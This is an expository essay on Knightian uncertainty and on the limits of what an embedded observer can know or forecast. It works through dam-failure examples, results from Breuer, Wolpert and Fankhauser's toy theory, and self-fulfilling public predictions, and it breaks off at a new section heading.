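# Knightian uncertainty and the limits of self-knowledge in risk assessment by agents inside the world

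## Risk, uncertainty and agents inside the world they model

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that no single, well-supported probability distribution describes. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished it from risk, where such a distribution is available. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have since disagreed about what he meant and whether anything fits the description. The disagreement matters to anyone who has to assess a danger, and it is harder to settle because assessors belong to the world they assess. They see only a small part of it, have limited capacity to represent it, and can change it through their conclusions.

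Suppose an engineer must estimate the chance that a dam will fail within fifty years, and the dam's owner will use her estimate to decide whether to reinforce the wall. In this invented example, a failure would cost 2 billion dollars, and reinforcement would cost 30 million and remove the danger altogether. The standard method is to compare the expected value of each choice, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the owner does nothing, the expected loss is 2 billion dollars times the chance of failure. This exceeds 30 million if the chance is above 1.5 per cent, so the method favours reinforcement if the engineer's estimate is above that figure.

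To get a number, she needs a model, a simplified representation of the dam and its surroundings. A state is one way things might be, in as much detail as the model allows. It might specify whether the foundation is sound or cracked, whether the spillway is clear or blocked, and how many cubic metres a second the largest flood of the next fifty years will reach. The model's state space is the set of all such states. Her credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and her prior is the set of credences she holds before taking account of new evidence.

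Suppose an engineer assessing a dam starts with a credence of 1 in 100 that it will fail, based on the record of dams of this type. She then finds water seeping through the foundation, and judges that such seepage is four times as likely in a dam that is going to fail as in one that is not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising credences on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that factor, so 1 to 99 becomes 4 to 99, a credence of about 3.9 per cent. She recommends reinforcement. A colleague accepts the factor of four but thinks a different group of dams is comparable, and starts from 1 in 400. He arrives at just under 1 per cent and recommends leaving the dam alone. Both have applied the formula correctly, so checking their calculations will not resolve the disagreement, though enough further evidence might.

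### From Laplace's intellect to the embedded agent

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that would have no use for credences between 0 and 1. It would know every force in nature and the position of every body at one moment, and it could calculate the whole of the future and the past from them. Laplace used this intellect in an essay on probability to explain what probability is for. In his view, nothing happens by chance, but people know only a fraction of what the intellect knows and need probabilities for the rest.

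Laplace did not ask where the intellect is or how it gathers its data. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes a letter in which Alan Turing, at nineteen, came close to these questions. Turing wrote that nobody can learn the exact state of atoms and electrons because our instruments are themselves made of atoms and electrons. The physics needs more careful treatment than he could give it in a letter, but he had noticed that anyone measuring the world must use part of it to do so.

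The modern term for an observer in this position is "embedded agent", which comes from work on artificial intelligence and means an agent that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) wanted to understand what it would mean to build a system that learns and pursues goals in the physical world, and they explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, together with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and they find that the best current theories of rational choice widely assume agents of this kind.

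"Embedded Agency" lists four overlapping features of embedded agents. Such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The engineer has all four features. Her report is meant to describe the dam, but it also affects the dam through the owner who reads it. The river basin is far larger than her brain and computer combined. She has to decide how far to trust her own judgement, and the flood that threatens the dam can also carry off her gauges.

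Ordinary Bayesian reasoning suits Alexei well, because he can start with a large collection of possible worlds and rule out those that conflict with what he observes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy has no room to store even one accurate, detailed model of a world. This is a problem for her, but it doesn't prove that probabilities can't represent her ignorance. Weather forecasters also leave out nearly everything about the atmosphere, yet Aaronson thinks their forecasts are arguably very well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain.

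### Knight's estimates and Keynes's missing numbers

Knight came to the subject by asking why profit persists when perfect competition ought to eliminate it. Hazards with known odds do not explain this, because businesses can treat them as regular costs. A champagne maker loses a nearly constant proportion of his bottles to bursting, so he counts the loss as a cost and passes it on to his customers. Nobody can predict which building will burn, but an insurer who covers enough buildings can turn the danger into a regular premium. Knight reasoned that profit must come from uncertainty that no one can pool in this way.

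Knight therefore distinguished three kinds of probability by how people arrive at them. He called the first a priori. The chance of a six with a perfect die follows from the equality of its faces, and it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find it. The second, statistical probability, requires counting, because no one can deduce from general principles what proportion of buildings in a region will burn. The only way to learn it is to tabulate fires. He called the third kind estimates. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his works does some figuring and forms a view of how it would turn out, but his situation is so nearly unique that there are too few similar cases to count, and there are no equally likely outcomes from which to calculate.

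Knight insisted that people, including the manufacturer, do judge how likely their own estimates are to be right, and that they express this judgement as a fraction, just as they would the chance of a fire. But he denied that the fraction measures anything objective. He also conceded that estimates differ from statistical probabilities only by degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and no decision is wholly without parallel. The dam falls somewhere between the two. Records of dam failures exist, but each dam has its own geology, age and maintenance, and the more closely the engineer matches her comparison group to the dam she is assessing, the fewer dams remain in it.

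Knight's second concession is more awkward for people who now invoke his name. He reserved "risk" for what can be measured and "uncertainty" for what cannot, but added that the difference has no effect on conduct when only a single case is at issue. The person feels towards his own probability estimate as he would towards any other odds. The distinction mattered to an insurer, who can group cases of risk but not cases of uncertainty. The owner of one dam has more or less a single case, and anyone who thinks the owner should act differently under Knightian uncertainty needs an argument that Knight did not supply.

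John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* also came out in 1921, went further in one respect. He took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and he held that some of these relations have no numerical value and that it is sometimes impossible even to say which of two probabilities is greater. In a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*, he wrote that the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead were uncertain, unlike a spin of the roulette wheel, because there is no basis for calculating their probabilities. The manufacturer can express his confidence as a fraction, but for Keynes the evidence may not support any number.

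The mathematician Frank Ramsey (1922) reviewed the *Treatise* and thought that Keynes had made too much of the difficulty. Keynes assumed that a probability relation holds between any two self-consistent propositions, even a pair such as "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Setting that probability at one half leads to contradictions, because treating red and green the same way would make the three probabilities add up to more than one. Keynes would conclude that the probability exists but has no number, but the example gives as much reason to doubt that there is a probability at all. The fact that people find such comparisons hard doesn't help Keynes much, because the difficulty could lie in people's abilities rather than in the evidence, as his argument required.

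### Three readings of "Knightian uncertainty"

Since Knight, writers have used "Knightian uncertainty" to describe at least three different conditions, and they often talk past each other because they don't distinguish them.

Sometimes they mean that there is no probability on which informed people would agree. Aaronson relies on this meaning when he calls uncertainty Knightian if rational people might never agree on how to assign the probabilities. He compares the chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from now with the chance that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years. Almost any reasonable person will put the first at one half. For the second, one well-read person might say one in ten and another one in a million. Both have definite credences, but neither has anything that would oblige the other to change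 their estimate. The engineer and her colleague disagree in the same way, on a smaller scale.

A single person may also look for a precise credence and not find one. Aaronson gives the example of an agent who puts the chance that a homeowner will default on a mortgage between 0.1 and 0.3 and is unwilling to narrow the range. If the engineer can say only that the chance of failure is between 0.5 and 3 per cent, the owner cannot choose by comparing expected values, because his best choice changes at 1.5 per cent. Some theorists represent this state of mind with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Knight gives a simpler example, in which a man knows that an urn holds red and black balls but has no idea how many of each. Daniel Ellsberg later made an urn of this sort famous. Knight thought the man would have to bet as though the colours were equally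 likely. One of the main points in dispute is whether his bet then reveals a credence he had all along or only that he had to choose something.

The remaining reading concerns outcomes that nobody can list. A probability distribution divides credence among the states in a state space, so a state missing from the list gets no share of its own. An engineer who approved a dam in 1930 could not have listed failure through a software fault in the spillway gates. This condition is called unawareness, and Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, interpret Knight's true uncertainty as the kind in which the set of possibilities is itself unknowable. They draw on his letters and unpublished notes, and trace the idea to his belief that the world is really indeterminate. Knight's book supports this interpretation less than they claim. He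 defines estimates by the lack of a group of similar cases, and a manufacturer can lack that while knowing that his new plant will either pay or not. Knight comes closest to their interpretation in a brief addition to a list of factors in conduct, where he allows for events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement.

The three conditions can occur separately. The engineer may hold a sharp credence that her whole profession disputes. The profession may instead agree on a vague range. Or its members may all assign a probability of exactly one in a thousand to failure from some cause that none of them has thought of, so that their number is precise but their list of causes is incomplete. An argument may therefore refute one reading without refuting the others. Someone who shows that every agent can be brought to name betting odds has answered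 the person with the vague range, but has not made two people's odds agree.

### Missing knowledge and missing probabilities

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025), a machine-learning paper, uses "Knightian uncertainty" much more loosely, for any uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and treats it as another name for what the field calls epistemic uncertainty. The paper argues that a single probability distribution represents such uncertainty badly. Under so broad a definition, that conclusion cannot hold in every case. Someone who doesn't know the top card of a well-shuffled deck lacks knowledge, but assigning each card an equal probability represents that uncertainty well.

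A thoroughly shuffled deck of 52 cards, lying face down, is in one of about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders. We know almost nothing about which one, yet the probabilities are exact. The chance that the top card is the ace of spades is 1 in 52, that it is any ace 1 in 13, and that the top two cards are both aces 1 in 221. Informed people agree on these figures, an individual can state them precisely, and the list of possible orders is complete. Knight would add that we trust the figures because we understand shuffling well enough to know that there is no reason to favour one order, which is stronger than merely not knowing of one.

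If a stranger instead arranges the deck by hand, out of sight and for his own purposes, the possible orders are the same and we still don't know which one is on the table. But we can no longer justify those exact probabilities, because they depended on the shuffle. Aaronson illustrates the contrast with software bugs. A bug that appears only when a random-number generator returns 3456 will rarely do harm, but one that appears only when the user types 3456 could matter much more, because for all the programmer knows, that is the one input the user cares about. The same problem can arise even when we lack only one fact. If the stranger lays down a coin and covers it with his hand, we don't know whether it is heads or tails, and it is debatable whether a probability of one half describes our situation or is just a placeholder.

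How much an agent doesn't know is a separate matter from whether a probability can describe its ignorance, so there are two questions about agents inside the world. The first is whether such an agent could ever hold a complete model, one that distinguishes every possible state of the world, including the agent's own. Possible obstacles are that the agent is part of what it models, that signals travel no faster than light, that some quantities cannot be measured together, and that some possibilities have not occurred to the agent. The second question is whether the agent can always express its remaining ignorance as a probability, or whether risk analysis must admit uncertainty that no single probability describes. This question would remain open even if a complete model were impossible. For example, an engineer will never know the position of every grain in the foundation of her dam, but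 she would not need to if the grains behaved like a well-shuffled deck, because a probability would then describe her ignorance.

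## Can an observer know the full state of a world it is part of?

A world made up of twelve on-off switches would have 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, possible states. If ten of those switches make up an observer, it can store a record of the world only in the settings of those ten, which allows at most 1,024 different records. The observer therefore cannot have a different record for each state of the world. Each setting of its ten switches is compatible with four states of the world, which differ only in the two switches outside the observer.

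This argument holds only if the number of states is finite. A quantity on a continuous scale has infinitely many possible values, so a part can have as many states as the whole. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12… and 0.34… gives 0.1324…, a single number that stores both. An observer could use this only if it could set and read its own state with unlimited precision.

The argument also holds only if the outside switches vary independently of the observer. Suppose instead that a law of this world forces the eleventh switch to match the first and the twelfth to match the second. Then only 1,024 states are possible, and an observer that knows the law can work out the state of the whole world from its own.

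Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, outlines the reasoning. Whatever information the observer has about the system, including about itself, lies in the observer's own state. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, it cannot tell them apart. At least one such pair always exists, because the system contains more than the observer.

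We still need to show that two different states of the world can include the observer in the same state. This is easy to see in classical physics. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent quantities that fix a system's state) than the whole world, so something outside the observer can change while the observer stays the same.

In quantum theory, an observer and a particle that can each be up or down can share a state that adds "both up" to "both down", or a different state that subtracts one from the other. A suitable measurement on the whole pair can tell these two states apart with certainty, but the observer's share of the state, which physicists calculate by averaging out everything else, is identical in both. Breuer infers that no observer can measure the quantum links between itself and an outside system, called EPR correlations after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Mayburov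 accepts the theorem but points out that the quantum formalism alone does not settle what an observer inside the system has access to. Breuer had to assume that it is this calculated share, an assumption Mayburov thinks is wrong.

Breuer's theorem holds for both deterministic and random worlds because it compares possible states at a single moment. The laws of motion determine which state comes next, which does not affect whether two present states look the same to the observer. The theorem guarantees only one pair of states that the observer cannot tell apart, and an outside observer might tell them apart easily.

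### Self-description

Some computer programs print their own complete text, which may seem to conflict with the theorem. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem. It implies that a programmer can write any program as if it already had a copy of its own text, and some program will do what she intended.

An instruction can produce a copy of itself if it uses the same words as both the instruction and the material for it. Here is an example: Write out the following words, then write them again inside quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again inside quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction writes out all of it, including the quoted part.

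This does not contradict Breuer, because a program's text is much less than its state. The program's memory changes as it runs, while its text stays the same. One record is enough for a fixed text, but the observer Breuer ruled out would need a different record for every state of the whole.

An observer can even hold a true description of the entire present state of its world. In the world of twelve switches, suppose each setting of the observer's ten switches describes those ten as they are and the other two as off. Every setting is then a complete description of the world, observer included, and the description is correct in the 1,024 of 4,096 states where the other two switches are off. But the observer cannot tell whether it is in one of those states.

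If somebody set the two outside switches by tossing fair coins, the description has a one in four chance of being correct, and the observer can know that too. If somebody set them for private reasons, the observer has no such figure, as with the deck a stranger arranges by hand. Breuer's theorem applies equally to both cases, so it gives no reason to think probability fails.

### Wolpert's inference devices

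*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) examines an observer's ability to answer questions correctly, regardless of the observer's size. It finds a limit that would apply even to an observer with unlimited memory.

Let *U* be the set of possible histories of the universe, where each history *u* covers everything that happens at all times. An inference device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the device's configuration in that history, including the question it is addressing. The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Both are functions of the history because the device is part of the universe.

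Let Γ(*u*) be some quantity, such as the weather at noon. The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup *x* such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history *u* where *X*(*u*) = *x*. The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, since it does not depend on when the device answers.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates the definition with a universe of only three histories.

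| History | Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?", because it concludes yes in history a, where Γ is 1, and no in history c, where it isn't. With setup 2, it correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 2?", because that setup occurs only in history b, where Γ is 1 and the device concludes no. So the device weakly infers Γ, although with setup 2 it would have concluded no whatever the value of Γ. Wolpert acknowledges that his definition counts even answers that are right by accident. This makes his impossibility results stronger, because they hold even under a very lenient definition.

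To prove that every device fails on some yes-or-no question, take the device's own conclusion *Y* as the quantity to infer. The device then needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion no?". But if it concludes yes, the correct answer was no, and vice versa. In symbols, it would need *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which is impossible because *Y* is either 1 or −1. Therefore, no device weakly infers its own conclusion.

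The question can also look like an ordinary one about the future. Suppose that the universe is deterministic and the device gives its answer at eleven. The laws of physics then determine the set of states the universe could be in at noon if the device concludes yes. At ten, the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside this set. The correct answer is yes exactly when the device concludes no.

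Wolpert infers that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, because even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted everything about that universe's future. This would hold even if the intellect could compute things no possible computer can, or send signals faster than light. A team of intellects with an overseer to choose among them would face the same limit, because the whole team counts as one device with its own conclusion.

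This is a worst-case result, however. A device fails if there is a single quantity it doesn't infer, and Wolpert's proof uses a quantity designed to defeat that particular device. He also proves that for any quantity chosen in advance, some device can infer it, and he grants that the limits often don't matter in practice, since we usually care about particular questions. The definition also requires certainty, so a weather forecaster who is right 999 times in 1,000 does not weakly infer the weather.

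Wolpert notes that his result would hold even if the device's program contained the correct answer, so the failure is also not one of missing information. The observer made of ten switches has nowhere to store the state of the other two, whereas Wolpert's device may have the answer in its memory and still be unable to give it as its conclusion. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what the engineer can find out about her dam. Whether the dam will fail is not defined as the opposite of what she reports, although her situation would be closer to the device's if her report affected the dam.

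Wolpert's probabilistic version does not require the device to be right every time. For each value the quantity might take, he finds the setup that best answers whether the quantity has that value, and subtracts the chance of a wrong answer from the chance of a right one. The device's accuracy is the average of these differences, which is 1 for a device that is always right and 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss.

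If the quantity is the device's own conclusion, the device always answers "Is your conclusion yes?" correctly and "Is your conclusion no?" incorrectly. Its accuracy is then (1 − 1)/2 = 0, whatever the probabilities of the histories. So allowing for error does not help with the question in the proof.

Allowing error makes much more difference to a second theorem, which concerns pairs of devices. If every setup of one device is compatible with every setup of the other, the two cannot weakly infer each other's conclusions. But if error is allowed, Wolpert can construct two such devices that infer each other with an accuracy as close to 1 as he likes. His construction works because the two are nearly always set up in the same way. If their setups are statistically independent, and each device is equally likely to have either of two setups, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. For example,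 both could have an accuracy of 1/2 by always being right about one of the two questions and guessing at the other. Wolpert compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, which also limits a product, but his framework cannot express Heisenberg's version because it has no measure of distance or time.

In 2017 he extended the framework to physical knowledge. Weak inference is too lenient a test of knowledge, because a device can pass by only ever ruling out colours for the sky. Under the new definition, Bob knows that the sky over Greenwich is blue, across some set of histories, if in those histories he would answer yes when asking himself whether it is blue and no when asking about any other colour. His method of answering must also be reliable in every history, including those outside the set, since he cannot tell in advance which history he is in.

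This has some attractive consequences. A rock on the moon doesn't know that it is in sunlight, even though the sunlight affects its temperature, because a rock cannot answer questions. And someone who knows the product of two huge prime numbers needn't know the primes, although the product logically determines them. But a device also weakly infers anything it physically knows, so every device still has some quantity whose value it never knows. The 2017 version therefore keeps both the restriction and the demand for certainty behind it.

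### A deterministic world with an epistemic horizon

Breuer's and Wolpert's arguments don't assume particular laws of physics. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, chose a simple set of laws and found a limit on what an observer can know about ordinary properties of other objects. They call such a limit an epistemic horizon. Their "nomic toy theory" describes classical particles that have definite positions and momenta at all times and move deterministically. The observers are particles too. An observer knows something only in the sense that its record, together with background facts about how the measurement works, implies it.

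In the smallest convenient version, a particle's position can be 0, 1 or 2, and so can its momentum, which gives nine states. Arithmetic wraps round after 2, so that 2 + 2 is 1 and 1 − 2 is 2. The object has position *q* and momentum *p*, and the observer has position *Q* and momentum *P*. The observer's record is its position, like the pointer on a dial, and it has no direct access to its own momentum. To measure the object's position, it starts with *Q* = 0 and interacts with the object as follows:

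- the object's position *q* stays the same, and its momentum changes from *p* to *p* − *P*;
- the observer's position changes from *Q* to *Q* + *q*, and its momentum *P* stays the same.

Suppose the object starts with position 2 and momentum 1, and the observer's momentum is 2. After the interaction, the observer's position is 0 + 2 = 2, which correctly records the object's position. But the object's momentum is now 1 − 2 = 2. The measurement has shifted it by an amount that depends on the observer's own momentum. The observer cannot read that momentum, so it cannot correct for the shift.

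The observer could instead have measured momentum, through an interaction that shifts the object's position but not its momentum. It could also have measured *q* + *p*, or *q* + 2*p*. Each choice narrows nine possible states to three, and no measurement can do better. Fankhauser and colleagues prove this with the Poisson bracket, a quantity from classical mechanics. For two combinations *aq* + *bp* and *cq* + *dp*, it equals *ad* − *bc*. An observer can learn both only if their bracket is zero. The bracket of position and momentum is 1, so an observer cannot learn both. Position and twice the position have a bracket of zero, but an observer who knows the first learns nothing new from the second.

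This is because the laws preserve Poisson brackets. The observer's record consists of positions, whose brackets with one another are zero and stay zero after the interaction. Each usable part of the final record combines a quantity of the object with a function of the observer's starting positions. The brackets among these functions are zero, so the brackets among the object's quantities must be zero too.

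An observer with two measuring particles might try to get around the limit by measuring momentum first and position second. In this example, the object again starts with position 2 and momentum 1, and the measuring particles have hidden momenta 1 and 2.

| | Object's position | Object's momentum | Observer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | none |
| After measuring momentum | 0 | 1 | momentum 1 |
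| After measuring position | 0 | 2 | momentum 1, position 0 |

The observer's two records together describe the object perfectly as it was between the measurements. They don't describe its initial state, because the first measurement shifted its position, or its final state, because the second shifted its momentum. Measuring the observer's own hidden momentum beforehand would only move the uncertainty, because that takes another measuring particle, whose hidden momentum disturbs the position of the first.

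The physicist Robert Spekkens had earlier built a toy theory on his knowledge-balance principle, under which someone who knows as much as possible about a system knows exactly as much about its state as they lack. In the example, two three-valued numbers describe the object, and the observer can learn one of them. Spekkens showed that a classical theory with this restriction reproduces much quantum behaviour, but he had to postulate the restriction. Fankhauser and colleagues derived it from deterministic laws and an account of what observers are. They noted that the restriction would not apply to an observer with direct access to all of its own state, but the observers in their account could read only half of theirs.

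### When the record is the observer's whole state

In August 2026, the same three researchers returned to that assumption in *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026). They varied the observer's record, what is known in advance about the measuring apparatus, and the kind of learning. The record may contain nothing, half of the observer's state (its position, for example) or all of it. The apparatus's initial state may likewise be unknown, half known or fully known. The observer may want to learn the object's state before the measurement, its state afterwards, or something that is true both before and after, so that repeating the measurement would give the same result. An observer whose record contains nothing learns nothing, which leaves eighteen cases.

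| Initial state of apparatus | Record | Object's past state | Object's future state | By repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unknown | Whole | All | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half known | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half known | Whole | All | All | Half |
| Fully known | Half | All | All | All |
| Fully known | Whole | All | All | All |

"Half" in the last three columns means the observer can learn at most half of the object's variables, as in Spekkens's principle. "Future" means the object's state after the measurement.

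An object's past state is the easiest to learn about, because an observer can simply swap states with the object. If the observer's record is its whole state, it then has a perfect record of what the object was like, even if it knew nothing about the apparatus beforehand. But the object is now in the apparatus's old state, which the observer knows nothing about. Learning the object's present state requires the same information to be in both the object and the record. If every joint state of object and apparatus is possible beforehand, every joint state of object and observer is possible afterwards, because the laws allow the interaction to reach all of them. The record is then compatible with any state of the object. Gonda and colleagues point out that this holds in any theory with reversible dynamics.

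An observer that can read its own whole state can learn the exact present state of an object if it has half-knowledge of its apparatus. It can prepare two particles whose states match in a known way, although neither state is known, then put one in the object's place and keep the other. It learns the object's present state by reading the particle it kept. It can also keep the object's old state, and so know both the old state and the present one. But it cannot learn the object's complete state and leave that state unchanged. Even when the observer's record is its whole state, a repeatable measurement gives at most half of the object's variables. The abstract of *The View from Within* omits the condition that the measurement be repeatable, but the limit does not hold without it.

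Full information about the apparatus removes every limit in the table, even for an observer that can read only half of its own state. But to record an object's state in this way, an observer needs at least twice as many variables as the object has, so a small observer still could not know a large world, and no observer could record its own full state.

The observer also needs a source of initial information. No process in the toy theory can make the state of an apparatus better known, so an observer that starts with half-known particles cannot produce a fully known one. Gonda and colleagues suggest that thermodynamics might explain why some kinds of initial information are available, for instance through the low entropy of the early conditions. They also assume that the observer knows the interaction and the apparatus without having to store that knowledge in its record. A real observer would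 have to store these facts physically, which would take up part of its limited memory.

### What the results assume and rule out

Breuer's theorem concerns the ability to distinguish every state the whole could be in, so the last line of the table is consistent with it. There, an observer that starts with a fully known apparatus, and whose record is its whole state, can learn the complete present state of the object while its record gives its own. If the two of them are all there is, it knows the state of its entire world. But its background information has already excluded most of the combinations, just as a law that tied the outside switches to the observer's would exclude three quarters of the states in the world of twelve switches. An observer that cannot assume such ties therefore cannot have a complete model, and how much it can learn depends partly on what it was entitled to assume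 at the start.

Wolpert's theorem holds however much of the world the observer could represent, and no amount of background information would overcome the limit it sets. But that limit is fairly weak, since it excludes only guaranteed success on every possible question. The toy theory comes closer to the ordinary sense of not knowing something, because it can prevent an observer from learning a normal property of another object. However, this result depends on the theory's particular laws and on imperfect information about the apparatus, and Gonda and colleagues warn that extending their analysis to full quantum theory is not straightforward.

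These limits would not excuse the engineer for missing a crack in her dam's foundation. Breuer's theorem implies that she cannot distinguish some states of a world that includes her, but those states may differ only in ways irrelevant to the dam. Even under the toy theory's laws, she could learn the positions of all the grains in the foundation if she gave up knowing their momenta, and the positions would show the crack.

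The results also assign no probabilities to the states that an observer cannot tell apart. The toy theory's horizon is the same whether the measuring particle's hidden momentum was thoroughly randomized or set by a process nobody knows anything about.

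## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The engineer's report can change the dam's chance of failing, because the owner reads it. A warning may lead him to reinforce the wall, preventing the failure she thought likely, and a reassuring report may lead him to neglect the wall. Philosophers and economists were arguing about such forecasts decades before Wolpert proved his theorem. They disagreed about whether a forecaster can allow for the effects of her own forecast, and later about whether someone making a decision can have any credence about what he will decide.

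### Popper and MacKay on self-prediction

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine that obeyed classical physics could not completely predict its own future states. To predict its state at noon, the machine would need a full description of its present state, and compiling that description would change the state. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write about each day than to live it and so falls further behind as he writes.

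Popper also drew on the logician Kurt Gödel, as Takács notes. Gödel had proved that any consistent list of axioms that a machine could generate and that is rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. Popper thought that a predicting machine would likewise be unable to answer some questions about its own future in time. He added that giving the machine information about itself might change what it did next. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped fulfil it.

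A second machine could still predict the first, as long as it doesn't reveal the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers therefore separate determinism from what they call embedded predictability, which requires that some subsystem of a universe can predict all of that universe's future events. They credit Popper with a similar distinction. The future could be completely fixed even if nobody inside the world could work all of it out, so Takács's conclusion that determinism contradicts itself doesn't follow from the paradox of self-prediction.

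In a 1960 article in the journal *Mind*, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, considered what happens when a person hears a prediction of his own choice. Suppose the brain is as mechanical as a clock, and a scientist calculates from the state of a man's brain that he will choose porridge over prunes. The calculation is based on his brain before he hears the result. If the scientist tells him and he believes it, his brain state changes, and the calculation may no longer hold.

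The scientist could try to find a prediction that would come true if the man believed it. MacKay replied that if the man disbelieved it, his brain would be in yet another state, to which the prediction did not apply. So there is no prediction of his choice that he would be right to accept and mistaken to reject. MacKay thought this distinguished choices from sneezes and blinks, which a scientist could in principle predict correctly even if the person heard the prediction.

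Wolpert complained that earlier arguments of this kind were informal. It is hard to tell from Popper's and MacKay's examples exactly what they needed to assume about machines and brains. Wolpert defined prediction mathematically and derived a limit that holds whatever the laws of physics are. But his theorem does not cover MacKay's case of a person who hears a forecast of his own choice and can still ignore it.

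### When a public forecast can be correct

MacKay also thought that a forecaster who tried to allow for the effect of his forecast would never finish, because he would have to allow for the effect of the allowance, then for the effect of that, and so on. Two articles from 1954 had already shown that this regress can end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether there is a public prediction that would prove correct if economic decision makers believed it. The social scientist Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where a published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind.

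Suppose a dam in poor condition has a 0.2 chance of failing if the engineer says nothing. The owner spends more on repairs when she announces a higher chance of failure. If she announces a chance *p*, the real chance becomes 0.2 − 0.5*p*, reaching zero at *p* = 0.4. Announcing 0.2 therefore lowers the real chance to 0.1. If she announces 0.1 instead, the real chance is 0.15, and if she announces 0.15, it is 0.125. As she keeps correcting her forecast this way, the corrections shrink and the forecast approaches 0.133. She can also find this number directly by solving *p* = 0.2 − 0.5*p*. If she announces it, the owner does just enough repair work to make it correct.

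A forecast that remains correct after people react to it exists whenever their response is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement makes only a small change in the real chance. Let *f*(*p*) be the real chance after an announcement of *p*. Because chances lie between 0 and 1, the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* = 0 and at most 0 when *p* = 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some *p*, and announcing that *p* gives a correct forecast. Simon relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

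The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster can find it by trial and error. If the real chance were 0.3 − 2*p*, falling to zero at *p* = 0.15 and staying there, the correct forecast would be 0.1. But if an engineer announced 0.3, the chance would become 0, and if she then announced 0, it would return to 0.3. To do better, she would have to know how the owner responds to numbers she has never announced.

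Continuity is a real restriction, since many decisions are all or nothing. Suppose the owner reinforces the dam if and only if the announced chance is at least 0.1, and that reinforcement cuts the real chance from 0.2 to 0.02. Then no forecast is correct, because the real chance is 0.2 after any announcement below 0.1 and 0.02 after any other.

A correct forecast becomes possible again if an owner who hears exactly 0.1 reinforces with probability 5/9, because the chance of failure is then 4/9 × 0.2 + 5/9 × 0.02 = 0.1. Reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs able to consult them, avoid contradiction by randomizing in a similar way. An owner might be willing to randomize if he finds the two choices equally good at a forecast of 0.1, but indifference gives him no reason to prefer 5/9 to any other probability.

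The response could also be continuous but very steep. If the real chance falls evenly from 0.2 to 0.02 as the announcement rises from 0.099 to 0.101, the correct forecast is about 0.1001. An engineer who announces 0.1 misses it by only about one part in 1,000, yet the real chance is then 0.11. Simon's condition holds here, but it is of little use to anyone who knows only roughly how people will react.

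Continuity can also fail in less contrived settings. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Repetition makes the problem easier. An engineer with hundreds of similar dams, all of whose owners use the 0.1 threshold, could announce just under 0.1 for four dams in every nine and exactly 0.1 for the other five. About a tenth of the dams would then fail, which matches her forecasts on average, but each individual forecast would be wrong, so the average doesn't help the owner of a single dam. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, studied a more general case, in which players of a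 repeated game use a public prediction to choose their actions. The prediction algorithm meets a standard called weak calibration, which treats nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same when comparing them with results. Its predictions are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

### Why accuracy is not enough

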